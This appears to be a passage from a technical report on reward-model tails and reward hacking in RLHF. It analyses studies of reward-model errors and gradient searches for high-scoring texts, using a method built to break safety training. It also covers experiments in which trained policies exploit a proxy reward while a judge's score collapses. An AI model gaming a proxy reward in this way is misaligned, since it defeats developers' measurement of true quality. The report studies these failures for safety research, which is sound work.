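A heavy tail of rewards is harmful only if it comes from the reward model's errors. Most of the top tokens are reasonable answers, such as "love", "freedom", "happiness" and "imagination", but some are not. In GRM-Llama3-8B, the second-highest token is a control marker that ends a text, and the top twenty include ".Nullable" and "InterruptedException", which are computer code. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, "sonder" ranks eighth and ninth. A writer coined the word in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. "Sonder" also scores well when the prompt asks for the worst thing ever, as do "depends" and "impossible", so these tokens earn reward for something other than answering the question.

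The ten models only partly agree about which answers are best. Skywork's newer Llama model ranks "disputed" and "opinion" third and fourth, whereas the Skywork Gemma models rank versions of "love" and "joy" highest. Much of the disagreement comes from the language model each reward model was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) tested the same ten reward models with 54 prompts. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than those built on Gemma. Errors of this kind recur across prompts, so they do not behave like independent noise.

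The 2025 study used EloEverything as an outside measure of true utility. Visitors to this website choose which of two things they rank higher, and it had 7,530 items and 1.8 million comparisons. Christian and colleagues had the reward models score every item as the greatest thing, person or concept ever. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.29 between models and people, and 0.55 between pairs of models.

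How people ranked the top-scoring item varied widely across models. "Unconditional love" scored highest on five of them, and people ranked it 59th. The top item for GRM-Llama3-8B was "Sports bra", which people ranked 2,167th. For ArmoRM it was the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which people ranked 3,997th out of 7,530, slightly below the middle of the list. Taking the item with ArmoRM's highest proxy reward therefore did no better than picking at random, even though that reward was not enormous. The comparison is rough, because the site's visitors are not a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not.

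Errors are just as clear at the bottom of the range. Words for violence score very low, as expected, but so do ordinary names of minority groups. People ranked "Black people" about 203rd on EloEverything, while the reward models ranked it about 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear too often in the rejected, unsafe examples of the training data. Optimization favors answers with high scores, so these errors make the affected words rarer. This is harmful, but it is a different harm from the one in the theorem.

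The models' scores also distinguish more finely among good answers than among bad ones. In eight of the ten models, scores on the "greatest thing" prompt rose faster with sentiment among positive words than among negative words. Scores correlated weakly with people's preferences at both ends of the EloEverything ranking, at 0.19 for the hundred items people liked most and 0.08 for the hundred they liked least. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, negative words scored higher, and the distribution was still skewed toward a few high-scoring tokens.

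### Weighting tokens by how likely they are

These distributions all weight every token equally. But the theorem and the KL penalty concern rewards under the base policy, which puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens.

Under equal weights, every token in the Gemma vocabulary has a surprisal of 12.5 nats. The top token scores 9.9 above the average, or about 0.8 units of reward per nat. The top 22 tokens as a group give about 1.0. For the Llama model, the figures are 0.9 and 1.1. These are original calculations using the mean over shared tokens. The highest-scoring tokens would therefore dominate the tilted policy only at a β below about 1.

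A real base policy would change the results, because it already assigns high probability to many of the high-scoring tokens. The appendix of the 2025 paper ranks tokens by their probability under ten versions of Gemma. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, the most likely answer is "Love", and "LOVE" is also in the top twenty. For the version without instruction tuning, the most likely answers are "The", "A" and "I", and "love" is not in the top twenty.

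Suppose a base policy answers "Love", which scores 4.28, nine times out of ten, and otherwise gives answers that score the vocabulary's average of −5.3. Its average reward is 3.3, and the best token scores only 1.3 above that. The skewness changes from +1.5 to −2.7, so the long tail is now on the low-reward side. Even at β = 0.1, a gain of 1.3 can offset the penalty for at most 13 nats of KL divergence. This example is invented because Christian and colleagues did not calculate the reward distribution under any base policy, though their data and the open Gemma models would make that easy.

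They tested whether frequent words score higher, using word counts from British English. Scores rose with frequency, by a statistically significant amount, in eight of the ten models for "greatest", all ten for "best" and seven for "worst". Positive words are also more common in English, and after a correction for sentiment the counts were five, two and eight. The correction therefore greatly weakens the evidence that the models overvalue frequent words on the positive prompts. A word's frequency in English is also a poor substitute for its probability as an answer to a particular prompt. If the bias is real, part of the reward error falls on texts with low surprisal. Optimization would then produce generic answers, which is a milder failure than finding a rare text with an enormous score.

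The choice between equal and probability weights also mattered when the 2026 paper compared two language models. For any two language models, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, multiplied by β, is the reward (up to a constant) that would turn one into the other through exponential tilting. Christian and colleagues calculated these log ratios from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B for every shared token and found large values on "junk" tokens that neither model would ever write. This happened because small probabilities have large negative logarithms, and the differences between those logarithms can be large too. Multiplying each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities removed the problem. "Freedom" then came first with 0.50, the fifteenth token had 0.02, and "Love" was second from the bottom with −0.39.

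That weighting works for describing how two existing models differ in behaviour. It would be a bad way to look for danger in a reward model before training, because a text that is rare under both models gets almost no weight, however high its log ratio. Training with a KL penalty can still favour such a text if its reward per nat exceeds β.

### Searching for longer answers

Scoring every answer quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. At a million scores a second, all pairs of Gemma tokens would take about 18 hours and all triples about 530 years. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues therefore applied Greedy Coordinate Gradient to GRM-Gemma2-2B. Other researchers had developed this search method to find strings that break a model's safety training. It starts from a text such as "x x x", uses the reward model's gradient to pick candidate token swaps, and repeats, keeping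 the number of tokens fixed.

| Prompt | Tokens in the answer | Highest score found | Lowest score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing, in one word | 1 (all scored) | 4.6 | −9.6 |
| Greatest thing, in one word | 2–3 | 9.4 | −12.6 |
| Best thing, in one word | 2–3 | 8.3 | −12.4 |
| Worst thing, in one word | 2–3 | 4.6 | −12.5 |
| Best thing | about 10–20 | 9.7 | −17.0 |
| Worst thing | about 10–20 | 7.7 | −16.0 |

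Two extra tokens doubled the top score on the first prompt, and longer answers added little more. If every token were equally likely and the average score stayed at −5.3 for all lengths, the best text found would give about 0.8 units of reward per nat with one token, 0.4 with three and 0.06 with about twenty. For a sequence of models to be heavy-tailed, reward per nat would have to rise with length. But the average for longer texts is unknown, the prompts differ, and the search gives only a lower bound on the true maximum.

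The short winners may also be fairly ordinary. One of them, which scores 9.0, is "LOVE" with a pair of asterisks on each side to make it bold. A pair of asterisks is the second most likely first token under the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, so a bold answer is probably close to what that model writes anyway. Part of the jump from 4.6 to 9.0 may simply be because a reward model trained on full replies penalizes a bare token as unfinished. The longer winners are stranger. The best is an ungrammatical string that praises "authentic Love" and ends by toasting a friend, and the best answer to the "worst thing" prompt states that there is no objectively worst thing.

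The one-token results may not hold for long texts. A reward model could give every one-token answer a moderate score and still give a few long texts extreme scores. A single token leaves no room for repetition, flattery or padding, and reward models are known to favour long answers. Scores also depend on how tokens combine, as the jump between one and three tokens shows. Under equal weights, a complete list of one-token answers reaches only 12.5 nats of surprisal, while a text of 133 tokens has more than 1,600. Kwa and colleagues used texts of that longer kind when they plotted reward tails for the models Starling and Pythia.

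## Sampling and searching for high-reward texts in two reward models

Nobody can score every text of 133 tokens, so evidence about longer texts has to come from sampling and searching. Kwa and colleagues did both with two open reward models: an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench.

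The samples came from two base policies. One chose every token uniformly at random. The other was Llama 7B-chat, Meta's chat model, which continued from five random tokens at temperature 1, drawing each token from its unaltered probabilities.

| Reward model | Texts scored | Distribution of rewards | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random texts of 1,024 tokens | close to Gaussian | light |
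| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random texts of 1,024 tokens | one peak, slight skew to the right | ambiguous |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat | skewed to the left | light |

The paper mentions in one sentence that Llama 7B-chat also scored the random texts, but the plots and discussion of results are for Starling.

### Reading the plots

A normal probability plot compares each reward with the value expected at the same rank in a Gaussian sample. Gaussian rewards fall on a straight line, and a heavier upper tail bends the line upward at the right. An exponential probability plot makes the same comparison with an exponential distribution. There, a heavy tail grows steeper without limit, while a tail lighter than an exponential bends downward. Kwa and colleagues also used the Hill estimator, which should settle near a constant value if the tail follows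 a power law.

For the texts from Llama, all the plots agreed. The normal plot was roughly straight, the exponential plot bent downward, and the Hill estimate never stabilized. For Pythia on random texts, the normal plot was also roughly straight.

Starling's scores for random texts were harder to interpret. Their tail was heavier than a Gaussian's. The exponential plot, which had one outlier, was consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. The Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated over the rest. Kwa and colleagues considered the estimate consistent with a light tail but called the evidence as a whole ambiguous.

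A Hill estimate of 0.20 does not seem enough by itself to establish whether rewards have a heavy tail. It corresponds to a power law with exponent 5, but a Gaussian with mean zero gives the same estimate from its top 4%, and about 0.16 from its top 2%. The estimate also depends on where the reward model happens to put zero. Even a true power law with exponent 5 would not produce very extreme values in a sample of this size, since the largest of 30,000 draws would typically be only about eight times the level at which the power law begins. These calculations are original to this report.

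A fitted tail distribution would have been more informative. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, describes the 2024 measurements as the closest earlier work to his own and points out that they included no generalized Pareto fit and no check that the estimate was stable as the threshold moved. For large samples, the standard error of the fitted shape ξ is about

(1 + ξ) / √n_exc

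where n_exc is the number of observations above the threshold. The top 5% of 30,000 scores is 1,500 observations. If ξ were 0.20, the standard error would be about 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish 0.20 from zero. The 2024 sample was therefore large enough to settle the shape of Starling's tail at that threshold, though not farther out.

Smaller samples can mislead. Zhou calculates that comparing two tails whose shapes differ by 0.10 takes at least 1,570 observations above the threshold in each sample, or about 31,400 scores per sample if the threshold is the 95th percentile. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, he measured the toxicity of one language model's answers before and after adding noise to its inputs. The noise seemed to raise the tail's shape from 0.69 to 0.97, and these estimates passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the shape was 0.907 without noise and 0.916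 with it.

In the same experiments, the toxicity classifier's scores had a heavy tail because of their scale. The scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, and on that scale the fitted shapes for four language models ran from 0.9 to 1.2, which corresponds to power laws with exponents near 1. Three of the four fits failed the test. After Zhou converted each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)) and used the top 1% of scores, all four fits passed and the shapes were between −0.18 and 0. A KL penalty is weighed against the reward on whatever scale the developer uses. If the reward were the probability itself, no answer could gain more than 1, however heavy the tail appeared, and at β = 0.1 that gain could offset at most 10 nats.

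### Why the tail depends on the base policy

The same Starling network gave one set of scores that looked light-tailed and another that might not be. These results are consistent because a reward model is a fixed function from texts to scores, and only a policy can make some scores more probable than others. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy as a generative model of rewards, in which the policy supplies all the randomness.

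The number-writing model from earlier shows exactly how the tail depends on the base policy. Its base policy added each zero with probability 0.01, which gave a power law with exponent 2. A probability of 0.1 would give an exponent of 1, and 0.001 would give 3. For the same rewards to be light-tailed, the negative log probability of each extra zero would have to be about ten times that of the one before. So a reward model with unbounded scores may still be harmless if the base policy makes high-scoring texts improbable enough.

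Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama sample because a chat model is a more reasonable base policy than a random one. That is the right choice for their theorem, but it doesn't explain why the random texts had the heavier tail. Those texts were also about eight times as long, so either the policy or the length could be responsible.

The sample from Llama also differs somewhat from the distribution a developer would face. Training optimizes answers to particular prompts, whereas these texts began with five random tokens, and the sample pools many different openings. If one opening in a thousand led to a heavy-tailed reward, only about 16 of the 16,000 texts would start that way, far too few to reveal the tail.

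### The highest-scoring text

Random sampling is a poor way to find extreme rewards, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for texts that Starling would score highly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster variant of the search method that Christian and colleagues applied to short answers. They ran the search for 1,000 iterations on texts of 133 tokens, with three candidate replacements at each position, which took about eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

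The best text scored 2.2377. Its natural log-probability under Llama 7B-chat was −1,339.70, so its surprisal was 1,339.70 nats. Consider a policy that writes this text 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama. With α = 0.01 and q for the text's base probability, the KL divergence is approximately

α · ln(α/q) = 0.01 · (−4.61 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

and the gain in average reward is

0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257

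The published formulas contain two sign errors. The first has −1,339.70 instead of +1,339.70, which would make the KL divergence negative, an impossible result. The second subtracts 0.3329 instead of adding it, which would give a gain of 0.0190. The published results of 13.35 nats and 0.02571 follow if the average reward of Llama's texts was −0.3329.

Kwa and colleagues note that a policy could gain far more reward at the same divergence by conditioning on high reward. With a divergence of 13.35 nats, it could produce only the highest-reward 1.6 in a million of Llama's own texts. If the rewards of Llama's texts are Gaussian, this raises the average reward by nearly 4.9 standard deviations, which is more than 0.0257 unless the standard deviation is below about 0.005.

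The text scored 2.57 above the average and had a surprisal of 1,339.7 nats, so its reward per nat is about 0.0019. A KL penalty would therefore prevent it from taking over the policy unless β was below roughly 0.002. At β = 0.1, a text with the same surprisal would need to score about 134 above the average to take over.

The best text the search found was nearly as improbable as random tokens. Its surprisal was only 40 nats below the 1,380 nats that 133 tokens would have if every token were equally likely, or 10.1 nats per token instead of 10.4. Uniformly random tokens would have an even higher average surprisal under Llama, because its probabilities are far from equal.

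This is partly a result of how the search worked. It maximized the score alone, whereas exponential tilting favours a text according to

U(y) + β · ln π₀(y)

A text that scored 1.5 above the average with a surprisal of 100 nats would have eight times the reward per nat of the highest-scoring text found, but a search for the highest score would not select it. Searching for the highest reward per nat would test the KL penalty more directly. This is possible because the reward model can score any text and the base policy can compute its probability.

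The figure of 1,339.7 nats is also for one exact text, and a policy could produce other texts that may score as high. If only ten of the tokens mattered, at about 10 nats each, and Llama could choose the others freely, reaching the same score would take about 100 nats, and the reward per nat would be 0.026. That is still low, but the calculation therefore gives only a lower limit on the reward per nat available at this score.

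### Beyond ten nats

The sampling reach is 9.7 nats for 16,000 texts and 10.3 for 30,000. The largest of 16,000 Gaussian samples is typically about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the plots for Llama's texts show the tail up to about that level.

Suppose a text had a surprisal of 20 nats and a reward 50 above the average. It would have about a one in 30,000 chance of appearing among 16,000 samples, so the probability plots would almost certainly look the same as they do now. But at β = 1, the optimal policy would produce it almost every time.

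The search could have found such a text only through a series of small changes that raised the score, or by chance. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out rewards extreme enough for catastrophic Goodhart, because they did not search the entire space. They put its size at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts, which is consistent with the longer texts of 1,024 tokens. The search used texts of 133 tokens, of which there are about 10⁵⁹⁹. Scoring a billion of them would cover about one part in 10⁵⁹⁰.

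Researchers do not have to examine every text, though, because β limits how rare a dangerous text can be. Suppose no text scores more than r above the base average. Any set of texts with total surprisal s then has a share of the tilted policy of at most

e^(r/β − s)

The original bound holds because Z, the average of exp(U/β) with rewards measured from the base average, is at least 1. If 2.57 were the largest possible r for Starling, events much rarer than 26 nats could not matter at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, the limit would be about 129 nats. But a search gives only a lower bound on r. If the true maximum were 50, the limit at β = 0.1 would be 500 nats.

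### Estimating the probability of rarer events

Several methods estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. They were designed to find rare failures of language models, but estimating the probability of a high reward is a problem of the same form. Here the texts come from the base policy, and the rare event is a reward above some level.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods for estimating the probability that a model predicts a particular next token. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, such as Python code or English words. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each method could then use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

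Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and weights each input by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and extrapolated into its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

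One of the importance samplers multiplies each input's original probability by the exponential of a score divided by a temperature. This is exponential tilting again, with the temperature in place of β. A policy trained by RLHF is therefore a rough importance sampler for the tail of its own reward. A developer who knew the probabilities of the trained policy's answers under both that policy and the base policy could weight the answers to estimate how often the base policy would score as high. The estimate would miss any kind of high-scoring text that training had not found.

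Importance sampling always gives an estimate of zero if the search never finds an input that triggers the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens for the rarest tokens in the same range of probabilities. Their alternative is multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It discards samples below a first threshold, copies and perturbs the rest, and repeats with a higher threshold. If one sample in ten survives each of ten rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻¹⁰.

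Splitting would work well where rewards rise gradually, as in the number-writing model, where a good text leads to a better one. It would not help find an isolated text with an extreme reward, because no texts with intermediate rewards lead to it. Parulekar and Liu partly avoid searching through texts by moving through the model's internal activations instead, but they have to sample from a fitted approximation to the distribution of activations, which limits the accuracy of their estimate.

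The best method depends on which errors a developer can tolerate. In tests by Parulekar and Liu, splitting was less biased than the strongest extrapolation method from 2024, which tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. The older method could still score better under a measure that heavily penalized underestimates. When a developer is checking whether a reward model is safe to optimize, an overestimate wastes effort, but an estimate of zero can falsely suggest that the model is safe.

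Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to models of ordinary size. They sampled from an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also measured how much ordinary testing misses. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

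Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated instead. For each of many queries, they estimated the probability p that a model would respond with a given unwanted behaviour, and converted it to the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line at high scores. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

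Over all test sizes, the straight line's prediction of the worst query was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a lognormal distribution to the whole sample. The straight line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the lognormal method 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues warn that a forecast from ten observations is sensitive to which queries are in the test, and that a small test may not reach the part of the tail that matters.

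Converting all these figures to nats shows how much each method adds to the reach of its budget.

| Method | Budget | Reach of ordinary sampling (nats) | Rarity estimated (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, small transformers | 65,536 model runs | 11.1 | 11.5 to 20.7 |
| Angell and colleagues, probabilities near 10⁻⁴ | 500 samples | 6.2 | about 9.2 |
| Jones and colleagues, worst of 90,000 queries | 900 queries | 6.8 | 11.4 |

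The largest improvement is less than 10 nats, and it comes from small models with artificial inputs. If an equally good method existed for reward models, 16,000 texts could reveal events with a surprisal of about 19 nats. That would be close to the 26 nats that matter at β = 0.1 if Starling's rewards stop near 2.24, but very far from the surprisal of the text that the search found.

Applying the straight-line forecast directly to rewards would also assume an exponential tail, so it could not test whether the tail was heavy. A developer would need to check the fit against larger samples or use a method that estimates the tail's shape, which brings back the uncertainty that Zhou describes.

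### Newer reward models

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, measured the tail of the reward distribution for a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used it to score solutions that the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated for problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They took two partial solutions and sampled 5,000 completions of each.

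A Gaussian fitted to the full distributions gave R² values of 0.985 and 0.971, where 1 is a perfect fit. Fitting a truncated Gaussian to the top 20% of the rewards raised the values to 0.9957 and 0.9989. Plots for nine more partial solutions showed skewed distributions whose upper tails also looked Gaussian.

A high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the points in such a comparison are not extreme. A calculation made for this report gives an R² of about 0.98 for the top 20% of an exponential distribution against the same truncated Gaussian. Both measured values are higher, so they favour a Gaussian tail over an exponential one. The evidence covers only the range that 5,000 samples can reach, about 8.5 nats, which is slightly less than in 2024.

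These completions also shared their opening tokens, whereas answers to a whole prompt have many different openings. Li and colleagues allow the width of the Gaussian to vary between partial solutions. Pooling Gaussians of different widths gives a heavier tail than a single Gaussian with the same variance, although if there are finitely many, the farthest part of the tail still follows the widest one. A prompt's reward distribution could therefore look heavier-tailed than the measured ones over the range that a sample reaches.

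Both these measurements and those of 2024 are of the proxy reward U. The error X can be observed more directly on tasks with checkable answers. If every incorrect answer to a problem has the same utility, their scores can differ only because of error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of low-utility answers that score above each level. The curve keeps getting steeper if the error is Gaussian, approaches a straight line if it is exponential, and flattens if it is heavy-tailed.

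Their tests on public data covered 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. They looked for cases where the highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. These cases were rare, and all were in code generation. The test uses only the ranking of the scores, so it cannot show whether any reward was large enough to outweigh a KL penalty. Thirty-two answers also reach only 3.5 nats for any one prompt. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can guarantee good behaviour in larger sets, because the error could have a heavy-tailed component too rare to affect the observed results.

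## Training a language model on rewards made heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues found that existing reward models looked light-tailed, but warned that future sources of reward might not be. Zhang and colleagues made a heavy-tailed reward by stretching the scores of an ordinary reward model, then trained a language model on it. In a second experiment, they left a reward model unchanged and trained a policy to exploit its weaknesses. In both experiments, they compared a KL penalty with stricter Rényi penalties. Their theory favours the Rényi penalties, partly because of their selector example, in which reward grows while mutual information stays bounded.

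### Stretching the scores of an ordinary reward model

In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, as the policy, and first fine-tuned it to follow instructions in a dialogue. The proxy reward came from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained on hh-rlhf, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. They used a third model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, as the judge. Its score stood in for true utility and did not affect training.

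Zhang and colleagues centred and rescaled the proxy reward using the initial policy's answers to 256 prompts, so a score of 1 is roughly one standard deviation above that policy's average. They then raised the size of the score to a power κ and kept its sign:

sign(U) · |U|^κ, with κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10

Setting κ to 1 leaves the score unchanged. The chances in the table assume that the original score is Gaussian.

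| Original score | Chance of a higher score | κ = 6 | κ = 8 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 16% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 729 | 6,561 | 59,049 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |

Stretching the scores makes the rewards for ordinary answers almost indistinguishable and gives the best answers very large rewards. In the classification by θ given earlier, a Gaussian-like score has θ = 2 and the stretched score has θ = 2/κ, which is 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5 for the three larger powers (κ = 6, 8 and 10). Zhang and colleagues call the stretching a stress test and do not claim that the original reward model is heavy-tailed.

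Zhang and colleagues trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind CUDA-L1. It sampled four answers of up to 128 tokens for each prompt and compared their rewards. Every run had β = 1 and lasted up to 1,500 steps. Every ten steps, they scored the policy's answers to 128 held-out prompts and estimated its divergence from the initial policy on 16 prompts.

Under the KL penalty, the stretched proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the judge's score rose at first and then collapsed. This separation was clear only with κ above 1 and became clearer as κ increased. Zhang and colleagues repeated the runs with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. At higher orders, the curves were smoother, and the judge's score rose more consistently with the proxy reward.

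### The same texts in the same order

Stretching the scores doesn't change the finite set of texts the policy can write, their base probabilities, or their ranking. If no original score exceeds M in absolute value, no stretched score exceeds M^κ, so every version of the reward is bounded and formally light-tailed. The top-scoring text is also the same for every κ, and in all four cases the optimal policy converges to it as β goes to zero.

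Training still went differently, and only the distances between scores can explain why. This is the clearest experimental evidence so far that formal tail type is the wrong property to ask about in a language model. For a Gaussian score, reaching 3 takes 6.6 nats. At that level, the reward per nat is 0.45 with the original score and about 990 with κ = 8. At β = 1, the penalty is larger than the reward with the original score and negligible compared with the reward with κ = 8.

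Making rewards heavy-tailed can change which style of answer scores higher on average, even when the ranking of individual answers stays the same. Suppose one style always scores 1.2, while a riskier style scores 2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2. With κ = 8, the averages become 4.3 and 25.6, so training now favours the risky style.

The collapse is harder to attribute to the heavy tail, because the transform also increases the spread of the rewards. If the original score is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the stretched score has a standard deviation of about 100 with κ = 6, 1,400 with κ = 8 and 26,000 with κ = 10. Multiplying the original score by 1,400 would produce the same spread as κ = 8 without changing the shape of the tail. By the formula for exponential tilting, this would have the same effect as keeping the original score and reducing β from 1 to about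 0.0007. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, so their results do not separate the effect of a heavy tail from the effect of a very weak penalty.

### How comparing answers in groups limits a reward

Whether the larger spread mattered depends on a detail of GRPO. The standard version standardizes each reward r_i using its group's average r̄ and standard deviation σ:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

The cap mentioned earlier for CUDA-L1 follows from this formula. Write d_i for r_i − r̄ in a group of G answers. The d_i sum to zero, so d₁ is minus the sum of the other G − 1 deviations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of those other deviations add up to at least d₁²/(G − 1). The sum of all the squares is Gσ², which gives

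Gσ² ≥ d₁² + d₁²/(G − 1) = d₁² · G/(G − 1)

and therefore

|A₁| ≤ √(G − 1)

The cap is 2.65 for a group of eight and 1.73 for a group of four. An answer reaches it when all the others in its group tie. A result in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets us check the first figure. For groups in which answers score either 0 or 1, the paper gives the standard deviation when only one answer succeeds. With eight answers it is 0.33. The successful answer scores 0.875 above the group's mean, and dividing that by the unrounded standard deviation gives 2.65.

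The exact cap depends on how a program computes σ. The formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) averages the squared deviations over all G answers, as above. Dividing their sum by G − 1 instead lowers the cap slightly, to (G − 1)/√G, or 1.5 for a group of four.

Zhang and colleagues cite the original GRPO, which includes the division by σ according to *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning. They list a "group-relative reward signal" among their settings without specifying whether they divided by σ. The omission matters because the division is optional in a widely used implementation. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, users can switch the division off, and the size of each update then depends on the raw scale of the rewards. If Zhang and colleagues kept the standard formula, the cap in their runs was 1.73, since they sampled four answers per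 prompt (the eight in their settings is the effective batch size).

Under the standard formula, a stretched reward cannot overwhelm the update through its size alone, but stretching still changes which answers training reinforces. The next table gives an original example for one group of four answers, with σ computed over all four.

| Original score | Standardized, κ = 1 | Stretched score, κ = 8 | Standardized, κ = 8 |
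|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.45 | 0.000003 | −0.66 |
| 0.8 | −0.29 | 0.17 | −0.65 |
| 1.2 | 0.48 | 4.3 | −0.42 |
| 1.6 | 1.26 | 42.9 | 1.72 |

With the original scores, training encourages the two better answers and discourages the two worse ones. With κ = 8, it encourages only the best answer and discourages the other three almost equally, including the second-best, which was above average before. If all four scores were negative, training would instead discourage the worst answer and mildly encourage the rest. A policy that learns only from the highest score in each group depends more heavily on whatever error produced that score. This could lower the judge's score even if no single reward is dangerously large.

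Standardization also changes what β means. As *Part I* notes, GRPO adds the KL penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the penalty is not divided by the group standard deviation. With β = 1, each nat of KL divergence offsets roughly one group standard deviation of reward. Multiplying every score by 1,400 then has no effect, and the objection about spread no longer applies. But the experiment also no longer tests the theorem's mechanism, in which a rare text has a reward so large that it outweighs any penalty on its surprisal.

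### Noisy updates or a bad optimum

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training process. They argue that occasional extreme rewards can dominate the estimated gradient and abruptly change the policy. This explanation is different from the theorem, which would hold even if training computed every gradient exactly.

Their explanation is plausible if the runs did not divide by σ. Half of all Gaussian scores lie within 0.67 of zero, and with κ = 8 their rewards are smaller than 0.05 in magnitude. About one answer in 740 scores above 3 and gets a reward above 6,561. The other answers have almost no effect on an update that contains such an answer. The small batches make this worse. If the batch size of eight counts answers, each update uses only two prompts, and the whole run samples about 12,000 answers.

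When rewards are divided by their group's standard deviation, the same explanation is much weaker. Each answer contributes its standardized reward times the gradient of its log-probability. If that gradient is never longer than L, the group's average contribution cannot be longer than L, because the squares of the standardized rewards average 1 and so their absolute values average at most 1. This bound is original to this report and holds for any rewards. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a related result, that when rewards are bounded, replacing one sampled answer can change the standardized gradient estimate only by a limited amount. An answer with an extreme reward can still determine the direction of its own group's update, as in the table above, but it cannot make that update large enough to overwhelm those from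 other prompts.

As a second way of making the reward heavy-tailed, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the unstretched proxy reward, which could have tested the noisy-gradient explanation directly. They drew the noise from a Weibull distribution shifted to average zero, and set its scale to the estimated standard error of the reward. They used shape parameters of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with smaller values giving heavier tails. With a shape of 0.2, about 93% of draws lower the reward, while 1% are more than 2,000 times the scale before the shift.

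If every scoring draws new noise, each text keeps the same average reward, so the optimal policy is the same with and without noise, under a KL penalty or any other. A collapse under KL in these runs would have had to come from the training process. But Zhang and colleagues list only Rényi orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for this test. At those orders, the judge's score typically rose and then levelled off for all four shapes, and it kept increasing with the proxy reward. Zhang and colleagues claim in the main text that KL control was unstable under both kinds of heavy tail, but the noise results in the appendix do not include the KL comparison needed to support this.

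The shape of the KL curves does not show the cause either, because true utility can rise and then fall without a heavy tail, as it did in the earlier example with three kinds of answer. The policies in Theorem 3 would look different, because they get very high reward with almost no divergence. In these runs, the proxy reward instead grew as the policy moved away from its starting point, which Kwa and colleagues had thought more likely.

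### What a Rényi penalty charges for

A Rényi penalty is larger than a KL penalty when a policy makes some texts far more probable than the base policy does. The order α controls how much larger, and the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. In this example, the base policy writes a certain text once in a billion answers, and a second policy writes it more often but otherwise copies the base. The divergences are original calculations, in nats.

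| New share of answers | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 16.1 | 18.2 |
| 100% | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

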